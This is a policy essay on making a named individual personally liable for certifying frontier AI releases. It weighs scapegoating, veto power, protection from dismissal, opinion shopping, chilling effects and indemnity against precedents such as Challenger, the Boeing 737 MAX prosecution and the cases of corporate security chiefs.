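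One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. American news coverage focused on their mistakes, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

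The pattern Elish describes can arise by accident from ordinary rules and headlines, without anyone choosing a scapegoat. It also explains what happens to the technology after a disaster. An AI developer could truthfully say that its procedures required a competent person to certify the model and that this person made a mistake. It could then appoint a new signer and keep the same testing methods, which may have been the real problem.

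Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators she described had minutes to act, whereas a signer would have days or weeks. She also found a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered nothing, so the technicians had no way of knowing. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. An AI disaster could easily be more sudden and more public, and reporters might have the signer's name within hours.

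### One signature on a collective decision

Many people shape a release before anyone certifies it. Researchers choose what to train, testers choose which dangers to look for, the finance department sets the computing budget for safety work, and the sales team promises customers a date. The chief executive weighs all this against a competitor's launch. A certificate signed by the head of safety records none of these choices, so it can hide who made them.

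The Hugging Face break-in is a possible example. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, commercial pressure had shaped the safety work long before there was a release to certify.

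But the number of people involved is also a good reason to require a signature. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", which is that when dozens of people contribute to a failure, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. If the law bars a release without one person's signature, at least one person has to decide, and everyone knows who it is. Colleagues can outvote a head of safety who objects in a meeting, but if the release needs that person's signature, the colleagues have to answer the objection or fix the problem. Liability strengthens the signer's position, because it is hard for a chief executive to dismiss an objection from someone who could be prosecuted for signing.

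Each argument is right about a different kind of law. A signature works as a veto if the company can't lawfully release the model without it and can't get someone else to sign instead. The signer must also have the evidence in time and be able to refuse without losing their job. If any of these conditions is missing, refusing either achieves nothing or does the signer too much harm, and the signature mainly gives investigators someone to blame.

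### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to hold in the hot gas. They advised against any launch below 53°F (12°C). Case materials from the Online Ethics Center include an earlier memo in which one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned that the company could lose a flight because of the joint.

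NASA officials on the call objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. Boisjoly later said the general manager, Jerry Mason, had pressed for the launch. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections, and NASA asked for the new one in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, declined to sign it. Joe Kilminster, a vice-president, signed it instead and faxed it from Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

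McDonald had the evidence and refused in time, but his refusal made no difference because NASA accepted another manager's signature. If the rules had required his signature, NASA would have had to postpone the launch or openly break the rules.

The fax that Kilminster signed also omitted the engineers' continuing opposition and McDonald's refusal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who decided to launch did not know about the engineers' original recommendation, or that the engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed sides. It concluded that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

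Kilminster was not a scapegoat, since he had heard the engineers and helped to overrule them. He also did not take the blame alone, as the commission criticised both Thiokol's management and NASA. It could do so partly because McDonald and Boisjoly told it what had happened. Thiokol then took away much of McDonald's work, but put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress threatened the company's government contracts.

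### The 737 MAX prosecution

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In October 2021, a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, on charges of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that evaluated the aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Prosecutors said Forkner had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, and had not told the agency. He had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

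A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours, AVweb reported. His defence was that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software changes. One juror thought the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying magazine.

Forkner was neither an engineer nor a test pilot, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. He made sure that flight simulators matched the aircraft, and he recommended to the FAA what training pilots needed and what their manuals should include. He could not have redesigned MCAS, but he could have told the FAA whatever he knew about it, and pilots who had read about the software might have coped better when it failed. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer who had worked on the MAX, said after the verdict that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but was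 also a scapegoat. Reed's description seems about right, though it makes Forkner an in-between case rather than a scapegoat in the strict sense.

Boeing avoided a trial in January 2021 by agreeing to pay roughly $2.5 billion, and Forkner remained the only individual charged, as Plane & Pilot noted. The Justice Department said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, according to Reuters (2022). Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle civil charges over what he had told investors. Shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight and settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

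The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticised prosecutors for going after a fairly mid-level employee while senior officers and directors escaped. But Forkner's job may matter more than his rank. Fraud usually requires a false or misleading statement, and Forkner was paid to make statements to a regulator. The executives who set the aircraft's budget and schedule made decisions, which are much harder to prosecute as lies. A release certificate would deliberately create the same imbalance, because the signer would produce possible evidence against themselves with every model, while the chief executive who set the launch date might write nothing down.

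### Evidence and a recorded veto

In both cases, important facts failed to reach people who needed them. A signer should therefore have a legal right to see any document and question any employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar access for internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. The options range from policies and organisation charts, through incident records and staff interviews, to logs and code. More technical access allows better checks but increases the risk of a leak. A signer would need the technical material too, because the flaw in Marsh's report was in how the testers had counted individual runs.

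Access to information can also expose the signer to blame. If the company sends 20,000 pages the night before a launch, the signer has officially received everything and will struggle to plead ignorance later. The law could let the signer decide how much time they need, and require the head of each testing team to sign a short list of known problems. A team leader who hid unfinished tests would then be liable for that, and the signer would have a good defence.

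A signer with all the evidence still needs the power to act on it. The simplest rule would give them the same veto as a Qualified Person. One employee could then block the release of a product worth billions of dollars, and sometimes that employee would be wrong. A law could instead let the chief executive override a refusal, but only in writing.

The British government has such a rule for public spending. The top civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money on something the official considers improper or poor value, the official asks for a written direction, which passes responsibility to the minister. In 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, asked for one before paying a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers gave the direction, and the charity closed that August. Nobody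 could reasonably blame Heaton for the grant, because the letters showed that the ministers had insisted on it.

An AI chief executive who overrode a signer could likewise have to sign the release certificate personally, take on the liability and send both documents to the regulator before release. This would do more to prevent scapegoating than to prevent disasters, since Kids Company got its money despite an official's objection. One compromise would let the chief executive override a signer's opinion that the remaining risk is too high, but not a refusal based on a fact, such as that the company plans to release a different version from the one it tested. For the most dangerous capabilities, an override could also require the regulator's consent.

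### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Few people will use a veto if they would lose their job for it. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them had a veto over releases, but the dispute is a useful test of what would protect someone who did. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

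OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

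The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. By their account, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

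Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, the researchers have an obvious reason to favor their own version, and a deleted message can't establish anyone's guilt or innocence. Someone could also break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work.

A law has to work whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, the law can't make a signer impossible to dismiss, because someone with access to everything could do great damage by leaking it. If the researchers are right, a ban on dismissing people for refusing to sign would not be enough, because a company could give a different reason. It could easily find one, since a signer regularly reads confidential reports and talks to outside evaluators.

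Existing law offers some protection. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their managers or to the authorities. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. California's general labour law also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, which should cover refusing to sign a certificate they believe is false. A signer who has reached no conclusion and wants another month of tests would have a weaker claim to protection.

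European data protection law offers two models for protecting a signer from dismissal. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer and may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. Germany allows dismissal only for a serious reason when the appointment is compulsory. The German rule suits a signer better because the employer has to justify the dismissal, so the employee doesn't have to uncover a hidden motive.

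An AI law could also prevent a signer's dismissal from taking effect until a regulator or another outside body has reviewed the company's written reasons. A company that suspected a leak could still cut off the signer's access immediately, but any refusal to certify would remain in force during the review. The protection would have to cover pay and duties too, since Thiokol sidelined McDonald without firing him.

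### Published dissent and shared liability

The officials who launched Challenger never heard that McDonald had refused to sign. To prevent this, a signer's refusal should go straight to the board and the regulator, with reasons. Staff who disagree with a decision to sign should be able to attach their objections to the certificate. If NASA had required this in 1986, Boisjoly could have attached his warning to Kilminster's fax.

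Telling the public is harder, because explaining in detail why a model's safeguards fail may also show people how to defeat them. The company could announce within a few days that the signer had refused and which part of the certificate was in dispute, then publish the technical reasons once it had fixed the problem. Publication would also put some pressure on the signer, since other experts could judge whether the objection was serious.

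In the Forkner case, the evidence pointed at the person who dealt with the regulator. That imbalance calls for some liability at the top, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. But an AI chief executive who only co-signed the signer's certificate could often defend themselves by saying they had relied on the expert. It would be better for chief executives to certify separate facts that they are well placed to know: that the signer received everything they asked for, that nobody tied the signer's bonus to the launch date, and that no one else had already refused to sign.

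Boards are harder to hold liable. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders who sue over poor oversight must generally show that directors had no system for reporting a central risk or consciously ignored the one they had. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) describes what happened after hackers attacked the software company SolarWinds. The two board committees responsible for overseeing cybersecurity had not reported to the full board before the attack, but a court found that this fell short of bad faith. Meanwhile, the SEC sued the company's head of information security, Timothy Brown, the first person in such a post to face a case of this kind. The SEC dropped its remaining claims in November 2025.

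Under these rules, a release certificate could reduce directors' risk of liability, because having a named officer certify every model is good evidence that the board had a system. Legislators who wanted directors to share the responsibility would have to say so in the statute. For instance, they could require each director to vote by name before the company overrode a refusal, and make those who voted to override it liable on the same terms as the chief executive.

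### Finding a more willing signer

A company that can't overrule its signer may look for another one. Suppose 80% of competent candidates would refuse to certify a model. If the company can ask ten of them in turn, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one will sign is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A certificate obtained this way would reflect a minority opinion among competent candidates.

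The company may not have to dismiss anyone to do this. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI's head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left that role for hands-on work on healthcare. The company had recently moved all governance of catastrophic risks to its Safety Advisory Group. Candela presented the move as a personal choice, but if a law had named the head of preparedness as the signer, an ordinary reorganisation could have left the post vacant. Regulators also can't treat every departure as suspicious, since twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by *Business Insider*'s count, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

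Company auditors face the same problem, which accountants call opinion shopping. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any significant disagreements from the previous two years. The outgoing auditor writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor about a disputed question before hiring it.

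An AI law could likewise attach each refusal to the model and its later versions, so that a new signer would have to respond in writing to the previous candidate's reasons for refusing. The ten candidates would no longer decide independently, because the tenth would have read nine refusals. Anyone who signed after that could hardly claim ignorance of the risk.

Regulators could also have a say in the appointment. European medicines manufacturers must notify the authorities before they change their Qualified Person, or immediately if the change is unexpected. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each new employee whom an aircraft maker chooses to certify work on the agency's behalf. It also made supervisors who interfere with these employees liable to fines. A regulator for frontier AI could approve a signer and a deputy in advance. The deputy could take over if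 the signer fell ill or resigned, but would need the regulator's permission to certify a model that the signer had refused.

A company could still choose an agreeable signer, and the approval process would probably catch only plainly unsuitable candidates. The regulator could learn more from the signer's record. Thirty certificates without a delay might mean that the company fixes problems before it asks for a signature, or that the signer always says yes. An inspector would have to read the files to find out which.

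## Effects on caution, candour and recruitment

Critics of personal liability warn of a chilling effect, but they use the phrase for several problems that need different evidence. The person who certifies releases may refuse almost all of them, including some that would have done more good than harm. An engineer who notices a flaw may mention it in conversation rather than in an email that a prosecutor could read. Most good candidates may turn down the certifying job. A developer may move its work to another state, or keep its best model for internal use, which a rule about releases would not cover.

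### The signer's own sums

Suppose a signer cares only about money. They will approve a release if

private gain from approving > chance of harm × chance of being held liable × personal loss.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it does, the signer has a 50% chance of being held liable, which would cost them $20 million in fines, legal bills and lost earnings. The expected cost of signing is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $100,000.

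A signer who stands to gain $50,000 from the release will refuse to approve it, even if it is worth $5 billion to society against $1 billion of expected harm, because the signer considers neither figure. A signer with a $500,000 launch bonus will approve the same model, and would still approve it if the benefit to society were only $0.5 billion, half the expected harm.

Changing the penalty can't correct both mistakes, because the first signer would approve only if the personal loss fell below $10 million, and the second would refuse only if it rose above $100 million.

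Pay and the consequences of refusing therefore matter as much as liability. If refusing carries a 10% chance of losing a job worth $3 million in future pay, approving avoids an expected loss of $300,000. That is three times the expected cost of liability, so the cautious signer with $50,000 at stake would now approve.

A company could pay the signer a fixed salary and protect them from dismissal, so that they gained nothing by approving a release. But a signer who cared only about money would then refuse every release, because approval would bring some risk of liability, however small, and no reward. The law's fault standard would therefore also have to bring a careful signer's chance of liability close to zero. The signer would then have little to gain or lose from either decision and could judge the release on its merits.

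Real signers also care about strangers' lives and their own reputations, and few people equate a prison sentence with a sum of money. Most refusals would only delay a release, so society would usually lose much less than the full $4 billion. The model is still useful for interpreting evidence from other professions, where people who fear liability often stand to gain very different things by taking the risk.

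### Doctors who can be sued

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives, or withholds, mainly to avoid a lawsuit. In 2003 researchers surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of being sued. Nine in ten said they practised defensive medicine, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). Some ordered unnecessary scans, and some avoided patients with complicated illnesses.

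Later surveys in other countries have produced similar figures. In *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims*, a survey of 1,797 doctors in Egypt, 89.6% admitted avoiding high-risk procedures and 84.9% ordering unnecessary tests. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how often doctors do these things. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84.4% of 211 doctors reported defensive medicine, yet their average score for how much they practised it was only 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 5.

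*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measured what doctors did instead of asking them. At the time, active-duty American service members could not sue over treatment in a military hospital, but their families could, and the service members themselves could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. When the government closed hospitals on some bases, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, which made the comparison fairer. The study found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the saving came from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

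The effect is real but much smaller than the surveys suggest. A similar gap between surveys and records appears for doctors giving up risky work. In *Effects of a Malpractice Crisis on Specialist Supply and Patient Access*, Mello, Studdert and colleagues concluded from the Pennsylvania survey that liability was reducing the supply of specialists and their willingness to perform high-risk procedures. In 2007 most of the same team checked insurance records for 1993 to 2002 and found that only a small share of high-risk specialists had cut back on such procedures during the state's malpractice crisis, not significantly different from the share before it.

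An unnecessary scan costs the doctor almost nothing, because an insurer or the patient pays. An extra month of testing could cost an AI developer a great deal of money, and the chief executive would tell the signer so. The signer would therefore face much more pressure against excessive caution than a doctor does. Extra tests may also be more useful in AI. Researchers have studied standard medical tests for decades, so a doctor who goes beyond them usually learns little, while another month of testing a new model might reveal a capability that nobody had looked for.

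Avoiding a high-risk patient is the closest medical equivalent of refusing to sign a release, but the patient can often find another doctor. If the law gave one signer a veto, that person's refusal would stop the release for everyone.

### Two security chiefs in court

Chief information security officers, who run a company's defences against hackers, have a job much more like a signer's. They assess risks they can't eliminate, work for executives who want to launch products, and help write statements that outsiders rely on. American authorities took legal action against two of them, which alarmed the profession.

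Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief when hackers stole data on 50 million customers and 7 million drivers in October 2016. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the FTC about ten days before he learned of the new one. He did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and Sullivan had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later.

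In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup* (2023), but the judge gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) described the case as probably the first criminal one against a security executive for mishandling a breach. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026).

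After hackers used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' systems, the SEC filed a civil suit in October 2023 against the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security to investors. Brown never faced criminal charges. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Chief Information Security Officers in SEC Crosshairs* (2023), the SEC argued that public statements did not match internal assessments that Brown had seen or his own presentations.

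A judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown in 2024 but let part of the fraud case continue. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. In November the SEC instead dropped the case for good, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), gives no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion".

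Neither man was pursued simply for misjudging a risk. Sullivan hid a crime from an agency that was investigating his company, and an AI executive who did the same would deserve little sympathy. Brown's case more closely resembles a dispute over a release certificate because it concerned whether reassuring public statements matched more pessimistic internal documents. It also illustrates the burden of an unproven accusation, since he spent two years defending himself.

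### Whether security chiefs left

When the SEC sued Brown, many people predicted that good candidates would avoid jobs like his. Intelligize's *Cyber Risk Disclosures in Crosshairs as SEC Charges SolarWinds with Fraud* quoted one security chief as saying the case would "likely have a chilling effect". Companies worried that they would struggle to fill these posts or have to pay much more, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

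Infosecurity Magazine's *CISOs Worried About Personal Liability For Breaches* reported that 62% of 1,600 security chiefs were worried about personal liability in 2023, and that a similar share said they would not join a company that didn't insure them against it. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) found that 78% of 650 security chiefs were worried, up from 56% a year earlier. In a third survey, covered in Alger's *CISOs respond* (2024), 49% said they planned to leave the role unless the industry took action. All three surveys were run by companies that sell security products and have a commercial interest in security chiefs being worried.

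The hiring figures are less alarming. IANS (2025), a research firm that surveyed 566 security chiefs in the United States and Canada, found that 15% had changed employer that year, up from 11% in 2024, though those who moved to another company's security department stayed in the profession. Average pay rose 6.7%, or roughly $21,000 on a median of about $320,000, a smaller rise than companies had feared. Cybersecurity Ventures' *2026 CISO Report* (2026) estimates that the number of security chiefs worldwide grew from 32,000 in 2023 to 35,000 in 2026, though this is a rough count by a firm that promotes the industry.

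The evidence doesn't support the prediction of an exodus. Security chiefs seem to have stayed and asked for better terms, and the share with directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against executives personally, rose from 40% to over 50% in a year. This doesn't rule out a loss of talent, because a survey of people in the job can't include anyone who turned it down, and a company that hired its fourth choice would still count as having a security chief.

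AI developers would probably find it harder to recruit signers than to recruit security chiefs. Breaches are common and rarely lead to a lawsuit against the security chief, whereas a signer would be the obvious person to investigate after a catastrophe. Far fewer people could competently certify a model than run security, so even a few refusals would matter.

### Warnings that nobody writes down

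The SEC's use of Brown's own presentations also worried industry leaders, who thought it would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*.

The worry applies to release certificates. Under a recklessness standard, Ellen Marsh, the hypothetical head of safety, would have been safest if she had not written "600 time-outs?" in the margin of the test report, because the note suggests she had noticed a possible problem. A lawyer might advise her to stop making such notes. Her testers would then start raising problems by telephone, and the next signer would inherit a file with no record of their concerns.

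There is little good data on how often people avoid putting problems in writing, because nobody can count the emails they decide not to send. Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?* covers a small survey of 100 people, 60% of whom said they were protecting themselves by clearly documenting who does what after an incident. This adds paperwork, but it records who is responsible rather than what is wrong. Another 27% were leaving it to lawyers or other colleagues to decide when a breach had officially occurred.

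Danish air traffic control provides better evidence. Before 2001, controllers who reported their own errors risked punishment and newspaper coverage, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then guaranteed confidentiality and immunity for prompt reports, and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year (Nørbjerg, 2003). The number rose because most near misses had previously gone unrecorded, not because flying had become more dangerous.

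### Protected reports in aviation

American aviation set up its system after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning on to TWA.

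Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so reports don't go to the FAA, which enforces the rules. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it normally won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it within ten days, had not acted deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

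Penalties for deliberately false certificates can coexist with legal protection for people who promptly report their mistakes, as they do in aviation. A mechanic who signs the maintenance log for an inspection that never happened can lose their licence, and a pilot who lies on a medical form can go to prison. But a mechanic who reports fitting the wrong bolt by mistake can usually keep working.

An AI law could make the same distinction. If a tester reported that the 600 unfinished runs had been counted as refusals, the regulator would not be allowed to use the report to punish the tester for the original error. Marsh could have the same protection if she learned of the error after signing and reported it within a few days and before anyone had attacked a hospital. The regulator could still use the test logs as evidence, so someone who had lied could still be punished after reporting.

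The harder problem is that a certifier has a reason to discourage testers from reporting concerns to her, even if the testers are immune, because a report proves that she knew. Sending each report to an outside body at the same time would help, since the certifier could no longer prevent a warning by asking testers not to write it.

Confidentiality would also be weaker than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a detailed report of a strange test result might quickly identify the team. Protection from dismissal would have to partly replace the anonymity that pilots have. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report safety incidents, but it contains no protection for employees who use it.

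### Leaving California

Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the perjury clause in California's SB 1047 a "surefire way to force developers to flee California". Google wrote that the bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta warned that it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

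Senator Wiener replied that technology companies had also said they would leave California over its 2018 privacy law, and then stayed. He added that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company could avoid the bill's requirements only by giving up its customers in the state as well as its offices.

Governor Newsom's veto prevented a direct test of the prediction. The nearest test is SB 53, in force since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco and continued releasing models. This counts against the general claim that state regulation drives developers away, but it is weaker evidence about personal liability because SB 53 requires no signature. New York's law is not yet in force, so it provides no evidence yet.

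Another forecast from 2024 shows that a predicted harm can occur without its supposed cause. Ion Stoica, a professor at Berkeley and cofounder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 became law, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill was vetoed, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that outperformed its American rivals. If the bill had been signed, many people would have blamed it for this.

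Withholding a product is a more realistic response than moving a laboratory. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it found regulation there too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection. A signer who feared prosecution in one country could likewise approve a release everywhere else. People in that country would lose the model's benefits but still face any cyberattack or pandemic it helped to cause.

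Developers could also avoid a state certificate more easily than a national one, and a national one more easily than one agreed among the countries where most developers and customers are. But California's market is so large that few developers could afford to leave it just to avoid signing a certificate.

### Useful caution and waste

Supporters of personal liability reply that the law is meant to make people more cautious. They argue that a rule that never delayed a release would have achieved nothing, and that some executives who find the job too risky may be people who would have certified any model.

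Personal liability seems to have a useful deterrent effect among security chiefs. In a survey for the internet company Fastly, 93% of organisations had changed their policies over the previous year because of concerns about personal liability, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fastly finds 93% of organizations work to reduce CISO liability risk*. At 41% of organisations, the security chief now had a greater part in strategic decisions at board level. If the respondents described this accurately, it is a gain, because a signer with access to the board would be harder to ignore. Another 38% had improved legal support for security staff, which protects the staff but not customers.

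Both kinds of change happen because both can reduce the signer's expected liability by the same amount. Suppose a month of work on a model's classifiers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The signer's expected liability falls from $100,000 to $50,000, and society's expected harm falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. Now suppose the signer instead spends the month collecting reassuring letters from consultants, which cut the chance of being held liable from 50% to 25%. Their expected liability also falls to $50,000, but the model is just as dangerous. If a month's delay costs society $100 million in lost benefits, the classifier work is worth five times its cost, while the letters cost society $100 million and prevent no harm.

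A law can make the first choice more attractive by giving the letters no weight. The published checklist proposed earlier would do this if each item had some plausible connection to reducing harm, and if regulators removed items that turned out to have none. The law could also require the signer to write down, before any delay, what they hoped to learn and what result would lead them to approve the release. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would do well under this requirement, because its chief executive blamed weak classifiers, and outsiders could later ask whether the classifiers had improved.

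When the risk is a catastrophe, a delay isn't necessarily wasteful just because the extra tests changed nothing. Frakes and Gruber used roughly that standard to identify waste in hospitals, where doctors treated patients less intensively and the patients did just as well. But suppose one month-long delay in 50 uncovers a flaw that would have caused $10 billion of expected harm. Each delay is then worth $200 million on average, twice its cost, even though 49 signers out of 50 will have held up a release and found nothing. A regulator would have to judge the delays as a group, across several developers and years, and with so few frontier releases it might wait a long time for a clear answer.

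## Insurance, indemnity and the limits of personal wealth

Suppose the hospitals in the earlier example sue Ellen Marsh, who certified a model without noticing that 600 of its tests had never finished. They would sue her employer too, since a company is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work and has far more money than she does. Suppose a court also orders Marsh herself to pay $40 million, a regulator fines her $300,000, and her lawyers charge $5 million.

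Few employees could pay that. Marsh's employer might pay under an indemnity, which is a company's promise to cover the legal costs and liabilities of its officers or employees. An insurer might also pay. The law limits both in ways that vary from place to place.

### When the employer pays

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Section 145 of the state's corporation law lets a company pay an employee's legal costs, damages, settlements and fines if the employee acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were not harming the company's interests. In a criminal case, the employee must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself create a presumption that they failed this test.

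Marsh would probably pass, because she honestly believed her certificate. But passing only allows the company to pay and doesn't require it to. The company must pay only the legal costs of directors and officers who successfully defend a case, and Delaware counts few people as officers for this purpose. They are mainly people in top posts, such as chief executive or finance chief, and the highest-paid executives of listed companies. A head of safety might qualify only by agreeing in writing to be treated as an officer.

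Everyone else depends on what the company has promised. If Marsh were an officer without such a promise, the board would usually decide whether she had acted in good faith, when its directors might want to blame her for the disaster. A signer should therefore get a written indemnity before signing. If the promise is in the company's bylaws, the directors normally can't cancel it after the event.

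California gives ordinary employees a stronger right to indemnity. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2802* requires an employer to cover the necessary losses an employee incurs as a direct consequence of doing their job. This includes losses from obeying an unlawful order, unless the employee believed at the time that the order was unlawful. A signer in San Francisco who made an honest mistake could therefore have a good claim against her employer even if she was not an officer, though a signer who knew the certificate was false probably would not.

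England is stricter about penalties. The *Directors' liabilities* chapter of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company pay damages a director owes to outsiders, but not a criminal fine or a regulator's penalty. The company also can't pay for the director's defence in a criminal case that ends in conviction. These rules apply only to directors, so a head of safety without a board seat would have to rely on her contract and the general law.

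The EU has no common rule on indemnities for managers, so national law decides. In Germany, a listed company can't limit a board member's liability in advance but may buy insurance against it, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026).

### What the insurance covers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance usually has three parts. Side A pays individuals when their company isn't allowed to indemnify them or can't, for example because it is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company when it indemnifies them, and *Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Directors Liability* describes it as protecting the company's balance sheet. Side C insures the company itself, usually against claims by investors.

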